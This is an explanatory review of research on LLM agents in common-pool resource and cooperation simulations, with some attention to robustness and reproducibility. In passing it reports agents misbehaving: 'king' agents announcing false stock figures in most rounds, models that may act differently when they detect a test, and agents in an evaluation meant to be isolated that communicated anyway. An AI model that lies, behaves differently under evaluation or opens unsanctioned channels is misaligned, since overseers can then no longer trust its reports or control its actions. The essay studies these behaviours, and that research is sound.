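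Each agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what the group leaves. An agent that takes one more dollar therefore gains about 8 cents in that round and costs each of the others 25 cents. If 84 dollars remain when the last agent chooses, it earns 28 dollars by taking everything and 21 dollars by taking nothing, so taking everything would gain it 7 dollars but forfeit all later rounds.

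The simulation has four versions. In the first, all four agents have equal rights and choose at the same time. In the second, one agent is a boss, who sees what the other three took and then chooses under the same 30-dollar limit. In the third, one agent is a king, who also goes last but can take everything that is left. In the fourth, the king first announces the size of the pool to the others and may lie about it.

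The paper covers eleven models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini-3.1-Flash, with five runs per model in each version. Adding up the results for all eleven gives:

| Version | Runs that reached round 12 (of 55) | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rights | 52 | 11.7 |
| Boss | 36 | 9.5 |
| King | 15 | 5.0 |
| King who announces the stock | 7 | 3.7 |

There are fewer independent observations than runs, because the models ran at temperature zero, where a model always chooses its most likely next word, and some produced the same results in all five runs. It is therefore safer to count models. Nine of the eleven survived less often with a king than with equal rights, and none survived more often.

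The groups with equal rights also showed some self-interest. Three models earned exactly 920 in every run, which is what a group gets by taking 60 dollars for eleven rounds and emptying the pool in the twelfth, which still qualifies as survival in SovSim.

### Wealth, rights or role?

No agent starts with anything of its own, so unequal starting wealth can't explain these results. Earnings became less equal later, as a result of the agents' choices. To test the effect of starting wealth, an experiment would have to give agents different savings but the same rights.

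The word "king" might have prompted greedy behavior, since the models' training text includes many stories about kings. To check this, the researcher replaced the labels with "Agent A" and "Agent D" for two models. GPT-4o-mini still lost the pool almost immediately in all five runs, and GPT-4o still sustained it in all five. Survival rates were unlikely to show a small effect, because one model always failed and the other always succeeded. The amount taken is a more sensitive measure for GPT-4o, whose king took an average of 30.0 percent of the remaining pool with neutral labels and 29.7 percent with the original ones. The label therefore made little difference for these two models. The test didn't include the boss version or any of the models that sustained the pool in only some runs, such as o3.

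The remaining factor is the difference in rights, and the clearest evidence on it comes from comparing the boss with the king, since both go last and see the same information. In the six models the paper compares this way, the pool lasted 8.2 rounds on average with the boss's limit and 4.5 without it. It lasted longer with the limit in 22 of 30 paired runs and shorter in only one.

The drop from equal rights to a boss is harder to explain because SovSim changes several things at once. The boss can take no more than anyone else, but it acts later, knows more and has a different title. Some groups adapted to having a boss. With GPT-5, the pool survived every time, but at the workers' expense. The boss took about 30 dollars in every round, while the three workers took about 9 each, which kept the total just below 60.

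A king's rights can also lead peasants to overharvest before the king takes anything. Some o3 agents in the peasant role reasoned that the king would take whatever they left, so they took the full 30 dollars themselves. Llama-3.3-70B's peasants were more restrained, taking 15 each from a full pool. Their king then took 60, and the remaining 15 grew back to only 30. In the second round, the peasants cut their harvest to 9 each, but the total of 27 still exceeded the sustainable amount, which had fallen to 15. This is similar to the overharvesting by fishers who don't adjust to a smaller stock.

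An experimenter could separate the effect of the peasants' fear of the king from the effect of the king's own harvest by replacing the king with a program that never takes more than 15 dollars. If the peasants still rushed to take 30, the king's right would be harmful even when unused.

The same right can also protect the pool. Gemini-3.1-Flash's peasants took more than their equal share in every round, but its king saw this and held back in all rounds but one, and the pool lasted all twelve. When the king could misstate the stock, the pool lasted only three rounds. In the six models the paper analyses statistically, the ability to lie didn't detectably shorten the pool's life, but it made earnings less equal. The kings in these six models announced a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds.

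SovSim follows a laboratory experiment by Cox, Ostrom and Walker, in which 19 human kings took an average of $18.16. The paper describes GPT-4o as the closest model to humans because its king took $17.40 in the first round. But the human kings played only once and had no later rounds to protect, so a fairer comparison is GPT-4o's final round, when its king took about $75.

### An uneven supply of energy

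In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) studied inequality among much simpler agents. Their simulation starts with 16,384 short programs made of random bytes. In each round, it pairs the programs up and gives each one 24 units of energy, and every instruction a program runs uses one unit. Programs that can copy themselves emerge by chance and reproduce by overwriting their partners. They can also steal energy, but a fifth of what they steal is lost.

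More energy makes a program run faster, which helps it overwrite its partner first. When a program with the maximum of 255 units is paired with one that has 24, it has a 91 percent chance of executing the next instruction. When every program received the same supply, stealing remained rare whether programs met random partners or only their neighbours on a grid.

The researchers then varied the supply by location. Populations with random partners stayed simple and low in energy, while those restricted to neighbours evolved more complex programs and ended with far more energy, a difference of about nine standard deviations. Efficient programs appeared first in the rich areas and later spread to the poor ones. Local pairing probably helped because a program's copies stayed near the energy that had supported it. The uneven-grid results cover energy and complexity but not stealing, so they are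 only indirect evidence about cooperation.

This inequality never ends, because the rich locations receive more in every round. If the supply were equal, a head start from a one-off endowment would disappear within about 18 rounds, provided the poorer program had not already been overwritten. A program that copies itself in 11 instructions and never steals saves 13 units a round, so it could go from 24 units to the maximum in that time. Perolat and colleagues' richer orchard region resembles the uneven grid, because whoever held it kept receiving more apples.

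### The same costs, two outcomes

The initial mix of strategies can also determine the outcome. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models AI developers who choose between safe and unsafe products, and users who decide whether to adopt them. A user can always adopt, never adopt, follow a free news source that guesses at random, or pay for one that is right 90 percent of the time. Strategies that earn more than the average become more common.

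In one example, a quarter of users start with each strategy. If 50 percent of developers start out safe, the population cycles indefinitely and safe development keeps returning. If only 45 percent do, every developer ends up unsafe and every user refuses to adopt, even though the costs and benefits are the same.

The payoffs may explain why 5 percentage points matter so much. A user gains 0.4 from a safe product, loses 0.8 from an unsafe one and pays 0.05 for the reliable source. Paying for that source is therefore better than never adopting only if more than about 30 percent of developers are safe. A developer earns 0.4 from each adoption and pays 0.2 for safety, which is worthwhile only if more than 62.5 percent of users follow the reliable source. At the start only 25 percent do, so the share of safe developers begins to fall in both cases. The outcome depends on whether enough users switch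 to the reliable source before safe developers become too rare for it to be worth paying for.

The cycle arises because, once more than about 88 percent of developers are safe, users do better by adopting everything and avoiding the 0.05 deduction for checking. Unsafe developers can then exploit them until checking becomes worthwhile again.

With slightly different costs, the researchers tried more than a million combinations of starting shares, and 38.6 percent of them led to complete defection. This figure would be the probability of failure only if every combination were equally likely.

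The researchers also simulated populations of 100 users and 50 developers who occasionally tried a strategy at random. These populations started with every developer unsafe and no user adopting, and they consistently escaped that state. Safety cost half as much in this test as in the example with 45 percent, which made escape easier. Selection was also weak. Under the paper's formula, a user who never adopts still has a 47 percent chance of copying a worse-off subscriber to the reliable source when it compares itself with one. Defection is permanent in the equations because vanished strategies can't return and small disturbances die out, but in a finite population with random experiments it may last a long time and eventually end.

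### Mixing selfish and collective strategies

Willis and colleagues varied the mix of strategies directly. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies that put either the group or the individual first. They then formed groups with every possible proportion of the two kinds, using up to 256 strategies at a time, and sampled each mix 200 times.

In their version of the commons, an agent takes either a restrained share of the stock or twice as much. If everyone takes the restrained share, they remove half of a full stock, which then grows back completely. If everyone takes the double share, they empty the stock in one round and it never recovers. Because each share is a fraction of the current stock, there is no balance point like the one at 60 tons. Under the game's equations, the stock survives from any start above zero if more than two thirds of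 the agents are always restrained, and otherwise dwindles to zero. This threshold follows from the designer's rules, as does the 50 percent threshold in AnankeLabs' anonymous commons.

The LLM-written strategies adjust to the stock and to others' behaviour, so their results don't follow this threshold exactly. In groups of four, Gemini's strategies did well in the commons whatever the mix. In groups of 64, they achieved only half the possible welfare even when every strategy was meant to put the group first. Claude's and GPT's collective strategies did well among themselves at every group size, but groups with a selfish majority did worse as they got larger. The number of selfish agents a group can tolerate therefore depends on the model and the group's size.

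The researchers next let a population of 512 users copy the model and attitude of more successful users, with occasional random changes. They ran this process for 2,000 generations and averaged the results over the last 100.

| Game and group size | Users with collective strategies | Share of possible welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Commons, groups of 4 | 56% | 91% |
| Commons, groups of 64 | 19% | 15% |
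| Public goods, groups of 4 | 40% | 65% |
| Public goods, groups of 64 | 11% | 4% |

Small groups can protect collective strategies because, by chance, some consist almost entirely of cooperators, and their members earn enough to be worth copying. Such a mix is very unlikely in a group of 64.

These figures show where the populations ended, but they don't establish that every starting mix leads there. The robustness checks the paper describes vary the strength of selection and the number of games per generation. Researchers could test the effect of the starting mix by starting some populations with 95 percent collective strategies and others with 5 percent, then checking whether they reach the same final mix.

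### How long a run must be

An effect of the start fades if groups with different starts become more alike, and locks in if they remain apart. No single number of rounds can distinguish the two in every simulation, because the time needed depends on how fast the gap closes. If it shrinks by the same proportion each round, the following numbers of rounds reduce it to a tenth:

| Gap closes each round by | Rounds needed |
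|---|---|
| 20% | 11 |
| 10% | 22 |
| 5% | 45 |
| 1% | 230 |

A twelve-round simulation can therefore show an effect shrinking to a tenth of its initial size only if the gap closes by at least 17 percent a round. At the lake where fishers take 40 percent, a stock that starts at 10 tons reaches only 74 tons in the twelfth month. A researcher who ended the simulation then might conclude that the low initial stock had done lasting harm, although the lake is full two months later.

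Lock-in can show up much sooner. With a fixed catch of 30 tons a month, lakes that start at 61 and 59 tons have 68 and 52 tons by the fourth month, and the second is empty after the sixth catch. But a slow decline can look like survival. The equations for Willis and colleagues' commons give a stock of 28 percent of capacity in round 20 if 70 percent of agents are always restrained, and 13 percent if 65 percent are. By round 100, the first stock has settled at about 20 percent and the second has fallen to about 1 percent. The 20 rounds of their experiment would be too few to tell a commons that stabilizes at a low stock from one that is collapsing.

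Researchers can estimate how long a simulation needs to run from a pilot study with a high and a low start. If the gap between the two is shrinking, they can use the rate to calculate when it will become negligible, and run the simulation at least that long. Populations that cycle, like the AI developers and users, need to run for several complete cycles, because two groups at different points in the same cycle can look permanently different.

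Random events make lock-in harder to prove. If 50 groups stuck in defection show no recovery over 12 rounds each, the results are still consistent with a recovery rate of up to 0.5 percent a round, or an average of one recovery per group every 200 rounds. Longer runs are unnecessary when the rules make recovery impossible, as they do once the stock in Willis and colleagues' commons reaches zero.

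Unequal rights need a different test because they affect every round. A longer SovSim run wouldn't show whether an early period under a king has lasting effects, since the king would still be there. The experimenter could instead apply the 30-dollar limit to the king from the fourth round on and compare the pool with one where the limit applied to him from the start. A pool with 15 dollars left after the third harvest could be full again three rounds later if nobody took anything, so any lasting difference would come from how the agents had learned to treat each other.

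## Whether results survive changes of wording, model and code

In the SovSim experiment, GPT-4o took almost the same share of the pool whether it played as "Agent D" or as the king. But in other simulations, edits that look just as minor have completely changed the results. Researchers who report that exclusion or turn order affects cooperation therefore have to show that the effect comes from that variable and not from the prompt's layout, the choice of model or a line of code.

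### The TRAILS audit

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a checklist for testing whether results are robust, called TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations). It sorts the designer's choices into three levels. The agent level covers the model, its memory and its persona, which is the description of the character it plays. The interaction level covers who acts when and what they can see, including turn order and observation. The system level covers the rules of the environment and the make-up of the population, including exclusion and the starting mix of strategies. TRAILS also separates changes to the simulation itself from changes to how the prompt presents it, such as turning a paragraph into bullet points. Researchers rarely test changes of presentation because they assume that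 texts with the same meaning will have the same effect.

Ye and colleagues tested that assumption with a ten-round prisoner's dilemma between two copies of a model. They described the persona, a strategic player who wants to maximise its payoff, in prose, in a bulleted list or in a table, and ran each version 30 times. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often when the persona was a bulleted list than when it was prose. The effect of format varied greatly between models.

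| Model | Effect of persona format on cooperation |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 77 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 76 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 36 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | about 1 point |

Anyone who had tested only DeepSeek-V3.2 would have concluded that layout doesn't matter.

GPT-5.2 also played against simple programs. Against one that always cooperates, it earned 2 points a round more with the table than with prose. This is the largest possible gap, since a player earns 3 points by cooperating with such a program and 5 by defecting, so the agent must have cooperated in practically every round with prose and in practically none with the table. With the bulleted list, its payoff implies that it defected in about 27 percent of rounds. Switching from prose to bullets therefore lowered cooperation by about 27 percentage points against this program but by 76 against a copy of itself,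 perhaps because two agents that retaliate turn a few defections into many. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, reports that interaction increases or reduces an agent's sensitivity to presentation depending on the model and the change.

Other changes mattered less. Describing the game in moral terms raised cooperation, while changing the format of the agents' memory usually shifted it by less than 10 points. In a second simulation, with 100 agents on a social network, changing how likely each agent was to act in a given round had no significant effect. Showing agents ten recommended posts instead of five made them interact more with others who shared their opinion.

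These prisoner's dilemma tests measure how much the level of cooperation changes, not whether a design variable keeps its effect. If a ban on overfishing raised survival from 20 to 45 percent with one prompt and from 60 to 85 percent with another, survival would depend heavily on the prompt, but the ban would add 25 percentage points either way. A change in level can still hide an effect by leaving too little room for it. GPT-5.2 must have cooperated at least 76 percent of the time with the prose persona, so a rule that encourages cooperation could have added at most 24 points.

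The names and order of the options can also bias a result. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) always labels the cooperative move in its prisoner's dilemma A and lists it first, so a model that simply prefers the first option would look cooperative. The paper acknowledges that nobody reran the experiment with the labels or order reversed. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) includes this kind of check for a different game, with one rerun that swaps the players' labels and another that swaps the action labels.

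Some findings hold when the prompt is reworded. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) reports that its models divided into egoistic and altruistic types under every prompt variation tested. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) finds that the language of the prompt strongly affects GPT-4o's behaviour but not Mistral's. Researchers therefore have to test robustness for each claim and each model.

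### What published descriptions leave out

Other researchers can repeat such tests only if they know how the original simulation worked. *ODD+LLM* proposes a standard for describing LLM simulations and reviews 28 published ones. The review scores each detail by whether an independent programmer could determine it from the paper and its linked materials or would have to guess. None of the 28 fully specifies its main call to the language model. Of the details about how the program builds prompts and turns replies into actions, 77 percent are at least partly unspecified. GovSim leaves 20 choices open, slightly fewer than the average of 25. One person did all the scoring, so these figures are approximate.

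Papers describe scheduling fairly well. The details they most often omit are less obvious, but any of them could distort a test of turn order or information.

| Detail | Papers that specify it fully | How it could distort a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Exact build of the model | 0 of 28 | The provider updates the model between two conditions |
| Rule for retrying a failed reply | 0 of 27 | A fisher who tries again sees a newer stock than the others saw |
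| Action after a final failure | 0 of 26 | A failed reply counts as a catch of zero and looks like restraint |
| How often replies fail | 0 of 27 | Readers can't tell whether failures affected the result |
| Limit on prompt length, and what to cut | 0 of 28 | The program cuts the list of catches whose effect the researcher is testing |
| Order of the prompt's parts | 2 of 22 | One condition puts the current stock last, where the model may give it more weight |
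| How much history agents see | 12 of 28 | Agents see too few months to recognise a repeat overfisher |

If five fishers each choose to catch 12 tons a month, they would empty the lake in three months. But if the program can't read one of their replies each month and records it as zero, the total catch is only 48 tons and the lake stays full. Fishing in turn needs a longer prompt, because the prompt lists the earlier catches, and longer prompts may produce more unreadable replies. The researcher could then conclude that turn order saved the lake when the cause was a parsing error.

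It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake by processing the catches in sequence but sending all five prompts at once to save time. Every fisher would then read the original stock, so going later would give no one new information and the researcher would find no effect of turn order. The amount of history also affects results. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varies it from 0 to 80 rounds across seven models and concludes that longer recall weakens cooperative intent.

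*ODD+LLM* also shows that a single overlooked instruction can change a simulation's results. In a published simulation, 24 agents repeatedly choose between two letters and score by matching a partner. The original prompt asks the model to predict a player's choice as an outside observer. In a rebuilt version using Claude Sonnet 4.6, 7 of 20 runs settled on the letter M. When the prompt addressed the model as the player instead, all 20 runs settled on M, about three times faster. Six other changes, including the layout of the memory and the rule for pairing agents, led to between 6 and 11 of 20 runs settling on M, which is within the range of chance.

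### A commons without a dilemma

In *Same Method, Different Task*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), who also wrote *ODD+LLM*, found a more serious problem in a simulation of their own. They adapted GovSim's scenario for groups of four agents that share a store of materials for eight periods. The store starts with 200 units and holds up to 300. Each period, each agent can request up to 36 units, and the store then refills by 10 or 20 percent of the empty space, depending on how much the group took.

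The program did not simulate a commons, because agents received everything they requested even when the store held less, so no agent could reduce what another received. The store also could not collapse. If the agents emptied it, it refilled by 10 percent of 300, or 30 units, before the program checked for collapse. All 135 groups therefore "survived", and anyone who looked only at survival rates would have concluded that cooperation was perfect. Every Claude Sonnet 4.6 group ended with exactly 30 units in the store because an empty store refills to that level, not because the agents coordinated precisely.

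In one condition, each agent also had to stay solvent. It started with a reserve of 50 units, added whatever it requested and lost 20 units per period, and it was permanently removed if the reserve reached zero. To last eight periods, it needed to request just over 13.75 units on average. Since requests harmed no one, the best plan was to take the maximum of 36 every time. Yet 22 percent of Claude agents, 25 percent of Llama 4 Maverick agents and 32 percent of Amazon Nova Pro agents became insolvent. Afterwards, the researchers asked the remaining agents how much they would take for each possible average request by the others, and none chose the maximum in every case.

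Downes and colleagues conclude that the agents responded to the dilemma in the description rather than the payoffs in the program. They attribute this to training on text, which teaches a model to describe conflicts of interest without giving it interests of its own. A simpler explanation is that the agents believed their instructions. They were told that the shared store could collapse and had little reason to suspect that it couldn't.

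That doesn't fully excuse the insolvencies, because the agents could have avoided them even in the dilemma as described. If all four had requested 14 units every period, each would have stayed solvent and the store would never have run out, even with a program that limited requests to what was available. The agents that failed held back more than the group needed. Downes and colleagues call their evidence suggestive rather than a test. A better test would be to tell some groups the true rules. If those agents still held back, they would be following a familiar story about shared resources. If they took 36 units, the agents given the original description had probably just trusted it.

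Agents may therefore respond to what the prompt describes, whether or not the program implements it. A researcher who adds a ban to both the prompt and the code can't tell which changed the outcome. Running scripted agents first would at least reveal an environment where the outcome can't change, as it couldn't under AnankeLabs' subsidy. In a repeat of their experiment, Downes and colleagues recommend limiting requests to the available stock, allowing a real collapse and varying the agents' personas. They also want a version that shows agents the same reserve calculations but doesn't remove any agents, to separate the effect of the threat from that of the added numbers.

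### Similar averages, different individuals

A simulation can match how a human group behaves without matching how its members behave. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used LLM agents to repeat a large experiment in which people played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. Of nine open-weight models, they chose a version of Llama 4 because its average cooperation came closest to the human data. Its agents reproduced the overall pattern, in which cooperation fell early and then levelled off.

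The LLM agents varied much less from one another than people did. On a lattice where everyone had four neighbours, human players cooperated 37 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points between players. The agents averaged 29 percent, with a standard deviation of 7 points. Identical players who each cooperated at random 29 percent of the time would have a standard deviation of about 6 points over 50 rounds, so the agents may hardly have differed at all. The agents also followed different rules from people. After defecting, agents on the lattice responded to their neighbours' cooperation in the opposite direction from people. Making a fifth of the players choose at random improved some of the matches with human results but didn't correct these rules.

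This lack of variety can hide the effect of exclusion. Suppose a rule bans fishers from the lake for the next two months if they catch more than 15 tons, and we compare two groups that each start with a total catch of 60 tons.

| Catches in tons | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | Empty after three months | Empty after three months |
| 9, 9, 9, 9, 24 | Empty after three months | Lasts indefinitely |

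In the first group, nobody exceeds the limit, so the rule has no effect. In the second, the other four fishers take 36 tons a month while the fifth is banned, and the lake is full again by the time the fifth returns. The groups have the same average catch, but an experimenter who simulated only the first would wrongly conclude that exclusion has no effect. Five copies of one model with the same persona are likely to resemble the first group.

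### Agents that keep to one habit

A null result can also mean that the agents barely respond to incentives. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), six players started with 40 units each and had ten rounds to put a total of 120 into a shared pool. If they fell short, there was a stated probability that a catastrophe would destroy everything they had kept. The group earns the most on average if nobody contributes when that probability is below 50 percent, and if each player contributes 20 units when it is above 50 percent. At 10 percent, for example, players keep an average of 36 units each if nobody contributes, compared with 20 if each contributes 20.

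Four of the five models contributed about 20 units at every risk above zero. Four also contributed when the risk was zero, where it could only cost them money. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly gave correct answers when asked separately which choice paid more, yet they contributed almost the same amount at low and high risk. Strong risk aversion could explain contributing at a 10 percent risk, but not at zero risk.

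Part of this arose because the prompt didn't state the player's goal. Adding a sentence to a neutrally worded version, saying that only the player's own cash mattered, cut Claude's average contribution at zero risk from 18.0 units to 0.3 and Gemini's from 19.9 to 1.4. With that sentence added, only GPT-5.6 Luna also distinguished low from high risk, contributing 7.7 units at 10 percent and 20.1 at 90 percent. One sentence in the prompt can therefore determine whether the same change in risk appears to matter.

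The agents did respond to other players' contributions. When the other players were scripts that always contributed a fixed amount, that amount explained 69 to 92 percent of the variation in four models' contributions, while risk explained at most 5 percent. Success was also less stable than average contributions. Deleting two phrases that hinted at an equal split raised Qwen3-235B's average contribution from 18.4 to 34.7 units, and its groups went from usually missing the target to reaching it.

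Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested whether models adapt over time. Four players repeatedly decided how much of 20 tokens to contribute to a shared pot. Over ten rounds, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round in the human data but rose by an average of 0.13 to 0.24 with Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes. The largest model did adjust its contribution when Teo told it what others would give on average, so it could respond to other players but didn't revise its behaviour as the game went on. In most tests it also kept contributing when the prompt identified the round as the last.

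This working draft covers one older family of models, and newer models can react to the end of a game. In the experiments of Huynh and colleagues, when the pool was short by one round of equal shares, Qwen3-235B contributed nothing in the last round in 92 percent of cases. Claude agents in the store without a dilemma also took much more in the last period when they had no reserve to maintain.

Exclusion can save a lake both by removing overfishers and by deterring overfishing. Agents that keep taking their usual amount aren't deterred, so a null result from them is weak evidence about agents that learn from a ban.

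### Testing whether exclusion raises survival

A researcher could test the claim that exclusion raises survival by using a GovSim-style lake and the two-month ban for catches above 15 tons. The claim should specify that the ban raises the share of lakes that last twelve months by at least 20 percentage points.

1. **Test the program with scripted fishers.** Five that take 12 tons must empty the lake in three months with or without the ban, and four that take 9 plus one that takes 24 must save it only with the ban. An empty lake must stay empty, and nobody may receive fish that aren't there.

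2. **Separate the description from the rule.** The experiment needs five versions.

 | Version | Prompt mentions the ban | Program enforces a ban |
 |---|---|---|
 | Baseline | No | No |
 | Full rule | Yes | Yes |
 | Threat only | Yes | No |
 | Unannounced rule | No | Yes |
 | Wrong target | Yes | Yes, but on a random fisher who kept to the limit |

If the threat alone works as well as the full rule, the agents are responding to the text. If banning the wrong fisher works equally well, the benefit comes from having fewer fishers.

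3. **Include somebody to exclude.** Half the groups should consist of five LLM agents, and the other half of four LLM agents and a script that always asks for 24 tons. The two kinds of group need separate analyses.

4. **Vary the presentation.** Every version should run with the persona as prose, as bullets and as a table, and once more with different names and a different order of fishers in the monthly report. The researcher then compares the effect of the ban across these four presentations, not the survival rates themselves. The wording should suggest no typical catch, since *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) identifies framing as a main influence on whether agents follow a suggested default.

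5. **Use models from several families.** Four would be a reasonable minimum, given that the same change of format moved cooperation by 76 points in one model and 1 in another. The versions should run in mixed order, so that an update by the provider affects them all equally.

6. **Check that the agents can respond.** In separate calls that don't affect the game, the researcher asks what happens to a fisher who takes 16 tons. An extra set of runs adds GovSim's universalization sentence, which states the safe catch. If agents ignore even that, a null result for the ban is uninformative.

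7. **Record every failure.** The researcher publishes the full prompts, the model versions and the number of unreadable replies, then repeats the analysis without the runs in which a reply failed.

Twenty runs for each presentation give 80 per version, about enough to detect a 20-point difference. Five versions, two kinds of group and four models bring the total to 3,200 runs, not counting the extra set in step 6. Twenty runs are too few to measure the effect precisely within one presentation, so this design would reveal only large differences between presentations. Ye and colleagues accept that no study can test everything. They suggest that researchers focus on the details most likely to affect their claim and list those they left untested.

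The audit ends with one of four verdicts. The claim about exclusion is robust if the ban raises survival by a meaningful amount in every presentation and model. It is limited in scope if the ban helps only groups that contain an overfisher, because that is a real difference between groups. It depends on the implementation if the ban works when the persona is written as prose but not when it is a table. The test is inconclusive and needs more runs if the range of plausible effects includes both zero and 20 points.

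## How far the results carry over to deployed AI systems

A ban on overfishing that works in simulation with every wording and model tested could still fail among deployed agents, because most commons simulations rest on six assumptions that a real service may not meet.

| Assumption | How it can fail | Design variables affected |
|---|---|---|
| Agents choose from a closed set of actions | An agent uses a tool or channel that the designer didn't consider | Exclusion, observation noise |
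| The group is known | Newcomers arrive, or one operator runs several accounts | Exclusion, starting conditions |
| Everyone shares a clock | One agent acts many times while another acts once | Turn order |
| The regrowth rate is known | Capacity changes, or nobody has measured it | Observation noise, starting conditions |
| No agent acts for a human | Owners set different goals or overrule their agents | Starting conditions, exclusion |
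| Nobody can leave or alter the game | An agent moves to another resource or changes the rules | All four |

In a simulation, the program lets a banned fisher do nothing but wait. But a deployed agent might open a second account or have another agent fetch what it needs. Agents may also share information that the designer meant to withhold. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI evaluation had communicated with one another.

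In GovSim, each fisher makes one request a month. On a real server, an agent that sends a request every second gets sixty turns in the time that an agent sending one every minute gets one, so speed may matter more than any turn order the designer chooses.

A wrong estimate of regrowth has much the same effect as a misread stock. If the fish left in the lake increase by 80 percent a month instead of doubling, the sustainable catch from a full lake falls from 50 tons to about 44. Five fishers who each keep taking 10 tons a month would empty the lake in the fourth month.

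Human owners can make cooperation easier or harder. A company that owns one of the five fishers gains by taking an extra ton, because it bears only 0.4 tons of the later loss. A company that owns three bears 1.2 tons and does better to hold back. The number of agents per owner is therefore a separate starting condition. A fisher that can move to another lake next month has less reason to hold back, because it bears none of the later loss.

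### The case against more classic dilemmas

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli argues that more prisoner's dilemma experiments are unlikely to help. Simple games give clear results that are hard to generalise, while in complex games it is hard to tell cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. The behaviour of current models also depends heavily on wording, and their training data probably included the classic games.

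Her other two objections are about why the agents appear to cooperate. A model that pursues goals poorly may cooperate because it fails to identify defection as the more rewarding strategy, and researchers could mistake this for safe behaviour. Models also sometimes behave differently when they detect a test, which is a particular risk when the scenario looks nothing like their normal work.

Tilli proposes studying the properties of agents instead. Researchers would measure how a property affects the outcome when agents interact, and separately measure how strongly a given agent has that property. She lists five groups of properties: basic motivation, understanding of oneself and others, communication and commitment, behaviour towards norms, and strategic ability. Examples include how heavily an agent discounts future rewards and whether it keeps a promise at a cost to itself. Researchers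 can test one property in many tasks, which makes it easier to rule out the effects of wording and general ability.

Isolating a property can still be hard. Tilli gives GovSim's universalization prompt as an example of how one property affects outcomes, but that prompt also tells agents how much they can safely catch. She acknowledges that researchers may overlook or misdefine important properties, and that an agent may show a property in one group but not in another. She therefore supports using simulations to test whether agents with known properties behave together as predicted, but opposes making the simulations themselves the basis for judging agents.

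### The case for comparing rules

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares rules that might get agents to cooperate without changing the agents themselves. The four games were the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game in which one player can invest in another who may keep the proceeds, and the traveler's dilemma, in which a player gains by slightly undercutting the other's price. The players were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The researchers prompted each to maximise its own points and ran every combination three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions.

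In their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, it gets 3 and its partner gets nothing. The researchers tested four mechanisms that can make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player.

- With repetition, the same players meet again with a probability of 80 percent after each round, so they can expect four more rounds. A defector gains 1 point now but loses 1 in every later round if its partner stops cooperating.
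- With reputation, players change partners every round and see how a new partner behaved in recent rounds. A fuller version also shows how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- With mediation, players may let a third party choose for them. If the mediator cooperates when both delegate and defects for anyone who delegates alone, a player never does worse by delegating than by defecting.
- With a contract, players agree on payments that depend on their actions. If a lone defector must pay its partner 1.5 points, cooperation pays more whatever the other player does.

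The agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use. Tewolde and colleagues prove that each mechanism can make cooperation stable among selfish players, although repetition and reputation do so only if another round is likely enough. Universal defection also remains stable, so the proof doesn't show what language models will do.

The researchers scaled the results so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. They then simulated selection, in which models that earn more become more common.

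| Mechanism | Equal numbers of each model | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller version | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time. Contracts produced the highest average score in the mixed population, but the models benefited unequally. Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have scored if every model had cooperated, while Claude scored 0.56.

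The differences between repetition, mediation and contracts nearly disappeared after selection, so their ranking depends on which models are present. GPT-4o and Qwen, for example, often failed to delegate to a mediator when doing so would have raised their scores. Selection changed only the shares of the six players, which did not learn. The high scores in the last column are therefore weak evidence that the mechanisms would withstand agents trained to exploit them.

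Tewolde, the lead researcher, describes the scores in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* as a starting point, because each score applies to one or two versions of a mechanism. Reputation might do better if agents could first agree on how to interpret a record. He proposes "mechanism cards" for platform designers that would describe what each mechanism requires, what theory guarantees, how it performed and how it failed.

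CoopEval has no resource stock that shrinks or regrows, so it doesn't show which mechanism would keep a shared resource from being depleted. Its program also carries out every contract and mediator's decision without error. In a deployed system, someone would have to collect payments and establish who did what, even if observations were noisy.

### Where the positions differ

The two sides agree on more than a reader would expect from their titles. Tilli accepts that safe interaction will also depend on infrastructure outside the agents, and Tewolde wants to test his mechanisms in richer settings. The foundation that published her argument also published his agenda and helped fund his work. Tilli mainly objects to treating cooperation in a game as evidence that an agent is safe, whereas CoopEval tests which rules work when agents are selfish.

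Tilli disagrees with Tewolde and colleagues about how much designers can learn from current models. Tilli holds that toy experiments with these models can't provide robust evidence about advanced agents in the real world, while Tewolde and colleagues present their results as a guide for people who build multi-agent systems. They could both be right about the level of cooperation and still disagree about whether one rule's advantage over another carries over to deployed systems. A direct test would be to reword the games, replace the models and check whether the rules still rank in the same order.

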